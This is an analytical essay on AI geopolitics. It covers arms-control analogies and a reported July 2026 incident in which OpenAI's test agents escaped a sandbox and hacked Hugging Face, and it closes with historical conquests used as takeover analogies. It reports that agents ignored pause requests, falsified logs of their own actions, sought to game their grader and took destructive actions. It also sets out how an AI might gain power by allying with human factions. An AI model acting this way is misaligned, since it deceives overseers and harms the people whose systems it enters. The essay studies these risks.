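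The Cold War is the usual precedent for talks between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies throughout, but they set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. The limits worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from satellites.

A central question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is whether AI permits anything similar. RAND, an American research organization, published this collection of papers with the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means roughly an AI that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people can.

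Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that other states can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same system running on the same chips. To find the military part, an inspector would have to look through a country's commercial and military secrets, which few governments would allow.

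Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a visible mark, such as a watermark or separate hardware, so that rivals could tell it from civilian AI. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets and government contracts. The cartel could ease a military rivalry, but it would do less to contain a misaligned AI, which could just as easily come from a civilian product that complied with the marking rules. For containment, it would be more useful to measure how much computing power a training run takes, which inspectors might be able to do without learning what the model is for.

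Poor verification does the most harm if falling behind in AI would be fatal. James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that it would be. He argues that no state could rely on AGI to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or to stop every missile fired in reply. It could never test such an attack in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Therefore, even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade another nuclear power.

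If Fearon is right, each government has less to fear from the other breaking a treaty. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves how severe a disaster must be for two evenly matched states to be able to settle on a pause. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Fearon's argument also concerns AI that a state controls. Nuclear deterrence offers no obvious protection against an AI outside state control, which has no cities that retaliation could threaten.

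The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous situation is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security, and he expects accidents, misuse or war as a result. The events of 2026 support Brundage's view. AI advanced very quickly, but the two governments did not become noticeably more open with each other, and faster progress leaves them less time to build an inspection system.

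How realistic an agreement is depends on what each side would do without it. Neither government wants a chatbot to start a war by mistake or a terrorist to get hold of its best model. Each would probably keep a promise to guard against these dangers even if it suspected the other of breaking it, because its own caution would still be useful. A channel for reporting incidents needs somewhat more trust, because a government must admit its own failures. A limit on training is hardest, since a country that secretly broke it could gain a great deal. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement from the September summit, and they were right about limits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. That habit would not slow the race, but it might let them agree on more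 after a serious accident changed their minds about the danger.

### What other states can do

About 190 countries took no part in these talks. García Herrero (2026) concludes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither power intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, is not part of the conversation.

A few of these countries have leverage, because chipmakers everywhere depend on machines from the Netherlands and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. These suppliers could require every buyer, American or Chinese, to accept inspections, but they have mostly supported American controls. Taiwan in particular would take a great risk by offending the United States, which it relies on for protection. Countries could also require data centers on their territory to report who is training large models there.

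Other governments can write rules for their own markets. South Korea has passed a law that singles out powerful AI systems, partly by whether their training took about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and China uses a similar threshold. The European Union places extra duties on the most capable models. A developer that wants to sell in all these places has a reason to run the tests once and use the results everywhere. These rules are far looser than the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would prohibit most training above a hundredth of South Korea's threshold. The rules also do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

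Amodei has proposed that democracies coordinate their rules, share chips and keep them from adversaries. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that such a group could not inspect the places where much of the danger lies, and that countries with no part in writing the rules would have little reason to obey them. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification now, with the countries most exposed to AI-assisted attacks at the center. The nuclear inspection system included rivals from the beginning, but Ryan admits that the record is mixed, because in 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of talks on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

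Smaller states will be tempted to choose a side instead. China offers them cheap open models, the American government promotes exports of its own AI, and a country that needs either one may not want to press its supplier about safety. These states could start more modestly, with their own version of the incident channel. Washington and Beijing have not defined a serious incident, but GCSP's article offers a list that includes stolen models, AI that attacks computers on its own and systems that deceive their overseers, with a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. Other governments could adopt these terms among themselves. They would need such a system anyway, because an escaped AI could reach computers in Kenya or Brazil as easily as those in China, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not warn the Kenyan or Brazilian government.

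## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the AI agents in the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do it. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two companies already did business with each other but had no channel for AI incidents. The United States and China agreed to set up such a channel two months later.

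### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to the message board. They decide not to stop the test. |
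| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's staff find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline, and testing resumes two days later. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents broke in and that it has told law enforcement. It does not know whose agents they were. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
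| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI sets off an investigation of its own agents. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |

Warnings did not spread widely even inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

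Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already canceled two of them while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI realized that its own agents were the attackers when it received this reply, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

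By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the investigation without naming them, but later confirmed the main sequence of events in its own report.

For four days after the public announcement, Hugging Face was looking for a criminal. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that once Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, knew whose agents they were, he said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. If the victim had been Chinese, the channel between Washington and Beijing could have let it learn sooner whose agents were responsible.

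### Why the investigators turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted AI to do most of the reading of more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, which they could use only through the developers' servers. The staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then installed GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. With it, they did in hours what would usually have taken days, and running it locally kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from leaving the company.

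The attackers faced no such obstacle, because OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards for the test to measure everything they could do. OpenAI also had a program that gave vetted security teams wider access to its models, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's access to the best American AI therefore depended on an arrangement it had not made in advance.

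The filters are still a sensible precaution, because if a developer lifted them for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a vetted model of their own ready before an emergency. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited the incident as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform.

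### What OpenAI, its rivals and governments did

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the unreleased model behind most of the attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its internal work, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue.

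OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals to slow down, though it had selfish reasons to act. Its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The pause also gave the campaign for a joint slowdown a recent example.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic and Meta to disclose their incidents, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

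The White House followed the case and Altman briefed lawmakers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The states went further, with 15 Republican attorneys general telling OpenAI in early August to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. These demands could help establish what went wrong, but they came weeks after the attack ended.

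### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study, excluded its own response to the attack, and could remove anything confidential from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason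 to worry about this.

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to anyone. Of the three state laws on AI incidents, only California's was in force, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that it requires a report to a state office, not to the public. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three laws define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three of these require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that meets all of these conditions:

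- It deceives its developer in order to escape the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.
- The way it does so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that agents had worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. This makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but a company's lawyers could still say that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage does not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

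Voluntary disclosure invites free-riding, because every developer can learn from another's accident, but the company that describes its accident in detail gives prosecutors and competitors material to use against it. Arnold and Llerena warn that open companies will get more scrutiny than secretive ones. OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. A developer whose agents attacked a less observant victim could keep quiet much more easily.

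### How united the agents were

More than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. They divided up the work, and one became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked ruining their own results by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. The defenders worked for separate companies that didn't know they had the same problem. Their access to AI depended on contracts, and the model that finally helped came from a country that the United States treats as a rival.

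The agents were less united than these numbers suggest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In Pettit's terms, the group could adapt its plans and assign roles to its members, but no member had the authority to commit the others to a plan.

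Cooperation also required little sacrifice from these agents. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for a general way to fool the program they expected to grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. A trick that fooled it would have been a best-shot good, because once one agent found it, all of them could use it. Some of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose.

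The incident does not show that AIs from different developers would unite. The agents ran on two models from one company, took the same kind of test and shared a system where they could leave messages. The model that drove the attack had also gone through part of its training while an earlier message board was in use. An Anthropic agent and a Google agent would normally have different tasks and no shared place to leave messages, and one might gain from the other's failure.

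AIs from different companies might still cooperate against humans. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents that trust strangers so readily might also follow instructions from another company's AI, although a defender could perhaps mislead them in the same way. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Abram Demski says that even hundreds of competing companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter, GideonF, replies that one of three such AIs might do better by siding with humans in return for, say, 80 percent of future resources than by splitting them equally with the other two.

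### Whether many owners protect humanity

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that division protects people (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a single AI takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030, mostly with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this scenario while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

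Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. A good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, so defenders would not have to win outright.

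This defense works only if the leading AI does not control every local security force, cannot hack all defenses at once, and does not dominate information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. These conditions are easier to meet if many people and institutions own capable AI. If a single project dominated, one mistake in training or one successful seizure of power could leave nobody able to resist. Buterin therefore wants capable models to spread widely and people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. He also supports slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and does not want a faster race.

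The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument. OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in, but a separate company's caught it. When one group of developers blocked the investigators, the investigators could still use an open-weight model that none of those developers controlled. Open-weight models were then several months behind the best closed ones, but this one was good enough for the investigation. If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI for both its monitoring and its AI, it might have learned of the attack much later.

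But these agents were a mild test of Buterin's defenses, because they were trying to pass an exam, not to seize power. Their activity fell when many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, so it is hard to say how much Hugging Face did to stop them. The agents had also run code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Nobody could undo the release of a biological weapon the way a company can replace its passwords after a break-in. Buterin expects AI eventually to help defenders remove nearly all the serious flaws from critical software, but he accepts that attackers would find many flaws in the meantime if they alone had the best AI.

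Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a single dominant AI would be dangerous but doubts that rivals would stay close enough to check it. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive once AI was improving very fast, and would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making one to take more than three months. Tom Davidson replies that a takeover would require years of building factories and other infrastructure, so a defender six months behind might still be in time. The dispute is mostly about how fast an AI could turn better software into physical power. The attack on Hugging Face cannot settle this because it took place entirely on computers.

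Demski raises a different problem. AI would develop the defenses, and if the best systems were allied with each other, they could fail to produce the one technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version. Hugging Face had to trust GLM 5.2 to read the attack records correctly, and METR left much of its analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Nothing suggests that either group's AI sabotaged the work, but having many models protects people only if some of them can be trusted.

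Separate ownership helped Hugging Face because it could watch its own systems and choose its own tools. But OpenAI's warnings stayed inside OpenAI, which hurt Hugging Face. Governments could fix this without merging any companies by requiring developers to warn one another and likely victims as soon as agents break out of a test. If OpenAI had sent such a warning on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over one of its services, Hugging Face would have had six days to prepare.

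## Rulers who invited a stronger outsider and lost to it

Hugging Face's investigators, blocked by American safety filters, got help from a Chinese model and owed its developer nothing afterwards. A ruler who asks a foreign army for help against a rival takes a larger risk, because the army may stay. Chinese emperors took this risk in 1120 and 1233, as did a group of generals and bankers in Bengal in 1757. Some writers on AI use similar cases to explain how a misaligned AI might gain power by helping some people against others.

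### The Song dynasty and the Jurchens

In the early twelfth century the Song dynasty ruled most of China. The Liao, an empire of the Khitan people, lay to its north and held part of a border region around modern Beijing called the Sixteen Prefectures. The two states had been at peace since 1005, but the Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year, and without the prefectures the Song had no mountain barrier to protect their capital, Kaifeng. In 1114 the Jurchens, a Manchurian people under Liao rule, rebelled. They founded their own dynasty, the Jin, a year later.

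Song envoys sailed across the Bohai Sea to avoid Liao territory, and in 1120 they agreed with the Jurchens to attack the Liao together. Neither side would make a separate peace. The Song would recover the lost land, though the two sides disagreed about how much of it. The Song would also send the Jurchens the silver and silk it had been sending to the Liao.

The Song court knew that the Jurchens had beaten much larger Liao armies. The king of Goryeo, in Korea, warned that the Liao were worth keeping as a shield and that the Jurchens were like tigers and wolves. Some Song officials also objected. But the Liao held land that the Song had wanted back since their dynasty began, and looked close to collapse. The Jurchens had taken nothing from the Song, and most of the Liao empire still lay between them.

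In 1122 the Song army twice attacked the Liao's southern capital, on the site of Beijing, and lost both times to what remained of the Liao forces. The Jurchens then took the city themselves. In 1123 they handed it to the Song with several of the prefectures, but first removed many of its people and demanded an extra annual payment. They had also seen how weak the Song army was. The Song then gave them a grievance by accepting the surrender of a governor who had rebelled against the Jurchens. The Jurchens captured the last Liao emperor in March 1125 and invaded the Song in November. They took Kaifeng in January 1127, and they carried off the Song emperor and his father. The Song court fled south and never recovered the north.

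The Song probably missed their last good chance to back out of the alliance with the Jurchens in 1122, when the Liao government in the southern capital offered peace and an end to the annual payments. But the alliance may have changed less than its reputation suggests. The Jurchens did nearly all the fighting and would probably have destroyed the Liao alone. The alliance mainly kept the Song from supporting the Liao, and it showed the Jurchens how easily they could defeat the Song.

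### The Song dynasty and the Mongols

The Song faced a similar choice a century later. Under a treaty of 1141 they paid the Jurchens 250,000 taels of silver (roughly ten tonnes) and 250,000 packs of silk a year. When the Mongols attacked the Jurchens in 1211, the Song official Qiao Xingjian argued for continuing the payments because the Jurchens, once an enemy, now shielded the Song from the Mongols. Others refused to subsidize the people who had taken Kaifeng, and the payments stopped. The Jurchens invaded the Song in 1217, partly to make up for land they were losing to the Mongols, which made a common defense even less likely.

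By 1233 the Jurchen emperor had fled to the town of Caizhou and was asking the Song for grain. His envoys warned that the Mongols had destroyed forty states and that the Song would be next. The Song general Zhao Fan reminded the court that the alliance of 1120 had also seemed firm at first but ended in disaster. The court sent about 20,000 soldiers and a large supply of grain to the Mongols anyway. Caizhou fell on 9 February 1234.

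Refusing would not have saved the Jurchens by then, so joining the winning side at least offered the Song revenge and some land. But the allies had not clearly agreed on who would get what. That summer the Song sent troops to occupy Kaifeng and another old capital, Luoyang. The Mongols drove them out, called the advance a breach of faith, and went to war with the Song in 1235.

The Mongols finished conquering the Song in 1279, and they relied heavily on Chinese help. Lü Wenhuan, who had defended the fortress city of Xiangyang against them for about five years, surrendered in 1273 and then helped them advance on the Song capital. Zhang Hongfan, a northern Chinese general, commanded the fleet that destroyed the last Song court.

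The Song could have preserved a buffer in the 1210s if both they and the Jurchens had put the Mongol threat first. But knowing what had happened in 1127 made the Song distrust the Jurchens at least as much as it made them wary of another alliance.

### The East India Company in Bengal

In the 1750s Bengal was one of the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire, and its governor, the nawab, ruled it almost independently. The English East India Company had traded there for more than a century. In June 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in a dispute over fortifications and trading privileges. Robert Clive retook the town for the Company in January 1757, and a treaty in February restored the Company's privileges. In March Clive captured the nearby French settlement of Chandernagore, which removed the one European rival that might have helped the nawab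 against the Company.

Siraj ud-Daulah had also made enemies at home. He had demoted Mir Jafar, a senior general, and threatened the Jagat Seths, a banking family that financed the government. The Jagat Seths had already helped replace one nawab, when Siraj's grandfather seized power in 1740. Siraj could take their money or their lives at any time, while the Company seemed to want only compensation and trade. Its army was tiny compared with his, and its directors were months away in London. The plotters did have some warning, since British and French forces had spent much of the previous decade backing rival princes in southern India.

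In a secret treaty that June, the Company promised to help make Mir Jafar nawab. He promised it 10 million rupees, with further sums for the residents of Calcutta, some land near the town, and payment for its troops whenever he asked for their help. Omichund, a merchant acting as a go-between, demanded a large share for his silence. Clive left the share out of the real treaty and showed him a false copy that included it. Omichund learned of the trick only after the battle.

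The armies met at Plassey on 23 June. The Company had about 3,100 men and the nawab about 50,000, but Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept most of the nawab's troops out of the fighting. Fewer than 30 of the Company's men died. Mir Jafar's supporters killed Siraj ud-Daulah soon afterwards, and Mir Jafar replaced him as nawab.

The treasury held too little to pay what Mir Jafar had promised, and the debt gave the Company power over him. In 1759 he apparently sought help from the Dutch, but the Company defeated them too. In 1760 it replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenues of three districts. Mir Qasim built up his own army and tried to end the tax advantages that the Company's merchants were abusing. War followed in 1763. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne.

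Mir Qasim then allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighboring Awadh. The Company beat all three at Buxar in October 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two adjoining regions.

Walt would expect threatened states to balance as the coalition at Buxar did, but it formed seven years after Plassey, when the Company was already paying its soldiers with Bengal's money. By 1760, the Company could remove the ruler it had installed, and the plotters of 1757 had no realistic way to undo their bargain. The plotters also bear more blame than the Song. The Jurchens did not need Song help to beat the Liao, but Clive would have had little chance if all 50,000 men facing him had fought.

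### Why the danger grew after victory

In each case the ally looked safe partly because the enemy had not yet been defeated. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that states may reasonably side with a stronger but more distant power against a weaker neighbor, and then find that they have helped that power defeat its strongest rival.

Suppose a ruler thinks that a neighbor has a 40 percent chance of conquering the country over the next ten years, and that a distant outsider has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk of conquest is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 46 percent. The outsider's chance is low because the neighbor stands in its way, so if the ruler allies with the outsider to destroy the neighbor, the remaining risk will be higher than the 10 percent the ruler might expect. The alliance makes the ruler less safe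 if that risk rises to 60 percent, but it is still a good choice if the risk rises only to 30 percent.

The outsider may also be sincere when it makes its promise. The Jurchens may have meant to respect the Song border in 1120, when they still had to defeat the Liao. Five years later they had a larger army, no rival behind them and a rich neighbor that had just lost to a weaker enemy. A better-worded treaty would not have solved this commitment problem, because nobody was left who could make the Jurchens keep it. The Song also strained or broke their own side of both bargains, which made it easier for their allies to attack.

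Kaufman and colleagues count a state as balancing only if it tries to check a power that could dominate the whole system. Joining that power against a local rival is bandwagoning, even if the state believes it is defending itself. By this standard, Mir Jafar was bandwagoning in 1757, even though he faced a much nearer threat.

The plotters in Bengal did not represent the province, but an outsider needs an invitation from only one faction. Keeping an outsider out is therefore a weakest-link good. A faction that expects a rival to invite the outsider also has a reason to do so first, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

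### The American alliance with France

The American rebels also asked a much stronger state, France, for help. France signed a treaty of alliance with them in February 1778, after the rebels captured a British army at Saratoga. At Yorktown in 1781, French soldiers made up nearly half of the besieging force, and a French fleet kept the British from escaping by sea. French troops then went home, and France gained hardly any territory from the war.

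French goodwill is a poor explanation, because France was fighting to weaken Britain, which had taken Canada from it in 1763. The treaty barred France from taking Canada back, but the Americans did not rely on the text alone. Later in 1778, George Washington opposed a plan to send French troops into Canada, partly because they might stay, and wrote that "no nation is to be trusted farther than it is bound by its interest".

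The table compares what each inviting party faced once it had won.

| Inviting party | State of the old enemy | Who paid whom | Other powers it could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Song, 1123 | Close to destruction | The Song paid the Jurchens | None strong enough |
| The Song, 1234 | Destroyed | The Song supplied the Mongols with grain | None strong enough |
| Mir Jafar, 1757 | Dead, with his army under Mir Jafar | Mir Jafar paid the Company | The Dutch, who lost in 1759 |
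| The Americans, 1783 | Still a great naval power, and still in Canada | France gave and lent money to the Americans | Britain itself |

The Americans avoided French rule mainly because Britain survived as a rival power. A French attempt to rule them would have pushed them back toward Britain, and France would have had to fight both across an ocean. This left the Americans free to negotiate preliminary peace terms with Britain in 1782 without consulting France. France also had no rich local treasury to seize. The war left it deeply in debt, whereas the East India Company could use Bengal's taxes to pay for its next war.

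The Americans also had their own army, congress and state governments, and the French never took control of any of them. Mir Jafar had an army too, but it was not very loyal to him, and many at his court were soon dealing with the Company for themselves.

### How often states unite against the strongest

Three disasters and one success are too few cases to show how such bargains usually end. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, asked the broader question of whether states generally stop one power from dominating the rest. Most evidence that they do comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon, so the researchers studied eight cases outside modern Europe, including the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek world as Rome expanded, and China before the Qin dynasty unified it in 221 BCE.

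For each of the eight cases, specialists asked whether power remained divided and whether states had tried to keep it divided. They asked both questions because states could have tried to balance against the leading state, by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying its methods, and still lost. One state usually came to dominate, and Wohlforth and colleagues count all eight cases as evidence against the claim that balancing reliably prevents domination.

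Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Balancing is a collective action problem, so states are tempted to free-ride. States are often unsure which power is the real danger, so they may resist a declining empire and help its successor, as the Song did. A rising power can also reward individual states for staying out of a coalition.

One state was most likely to dominate the others when it could govern conquered land well enough to draw strength from it and no new great power entered from outside. Neither condition held for long in Europe, where Russia and later the United States joined the system. Both might hold for an advanced AI. It could assign as many copies of itself to administration as its hardware allowed, and no new power could arrive from outside to help humanity.

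Eight failures do not show that balancing always fails. Wohlforth and colleagues argue that the choice of cases hardly matters, because one clear counterexample refutes a universal law. One counterexample is enough for that, but estimating how often balancing fails requires a representative sample. Kaufman and colleagues also compared their results with data covering most of known international history, and found that systems with several great powers had often given way to one dominant state. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), that only weaker versions of the theory could survive the evidence. In those versions, states often react to a stronger power but do not necessarily stop it.

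We can't tell from these cases how often an invited ally turns on its host. Famous cases probably exaggerate the danger, because conquests are more memorable than allies who help and then go home. Suppose 10 of every 100 invited allies conquer their hosts, and people remember 90 percent of the conquests but only 10 percent of the other alliances. They would remember nine of each, and so would think the risk is one in two when it is one in ten.

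In 1585, Queen Elizabeth of England sent troops to help the Dutch rebels against Spain and took control of two Dutch towns as security for her costs. England returned both in 1616, after the Dutch settled the debt for less than they owed. As with France and the Americans, the common enemy was still strong while the helper had troops in the country.

### How writers on AI use conquest

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined, though people often assume it would have to be. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how small groups of Europeans used moderately better technology and a great deal of local help to defeat far larger powers.

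Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, when the empire was near the end of a civil war, and ruled for a time through local figureheads. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, also with the help of local allies.

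Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process. A newcomer wins a small fight, gains allies, uses them in the next fight and gradually becomes the leader everyone expects others to obey. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might likewise advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler. The conquistadors succeeded despite fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves.

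Critics objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs, and an epidemic had helped to start the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three history books. He points out that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but Afonso took ports, not whole empires, so his case is weaker evidence for a complete takeover. Kokotajlo also argues that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the empires far stronger than the invaders on paper. This assumes that a society can still fight in proportion to its numbers after losing most of its people and leaders, which is doubtful.

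Kokotajlo's choice of cases also raises the problem of selection. He says he predicted that he would find a third example, then went looking and found Afonso, whom he had not heard of before. That is better than picking three favorites, but he was still searching for successes. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that perhaps a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and that some early attempts on India had probably failed.

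Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that local people made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that brought down the Aztecs, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies as well. He thinks human factions pursuing their own interests could carry out much of the subjugation of humanity for AI. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the East India Company as another example, since it allied with one Indian kingdom against another.

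The Aztecs' enemies had some reason to side with Cortés. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico did not see themselves as one side, and had long looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. The people of Tlaxcala, who gave Cortés crucial help, kept a favored status under Spanish rule. For them, the bargain may have been better than continued war with the Aztecs. Some human factions might likewise judge that accepting an AI's help is better than continuing to struggle against their rivals, and they might be right for a while.

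### Homelands and taxpayers

Human conquerors relied on human fighters, but Shulman argued that an AI could need far fewer allies if it made each one much stronger, for example by improving their weapons' targeting. Patel objected that the Taliban had outlasted the United States in Afghanistan with decades-old rifles. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position but operated under legal and ethical limits and could not watch everyone. An AI with access to billions of phone cameras and microphones might manage to watch everyone, which would make a late rebellion much harder.

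Conquerors also had homelands that constrained them. France had to consider its own coasts and debts before it challenged anyone in America. Britain's Parliament investigated Clive and began to regulate the Company in 1773, which could still restrain later governors although it came too late for Mir Jafar. An AI would have no parliament to answer to, and Shulman suggests that it might not mind losing individual copies if others survived.

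But a young AI would have a weakness that Cortés did not. It would depend on computers and electricity in a country that could shut it down, whereas Cortés's home base in Spain was beyond the Aztecs' reach. Its developers can also study, retrain and test it before anyone relies on it. These advantages last only while people control the hardware and know which systems to distrust. An AI that moved to a friendly government's data centers would have a safer base, closer to what Cortés had in Spain.

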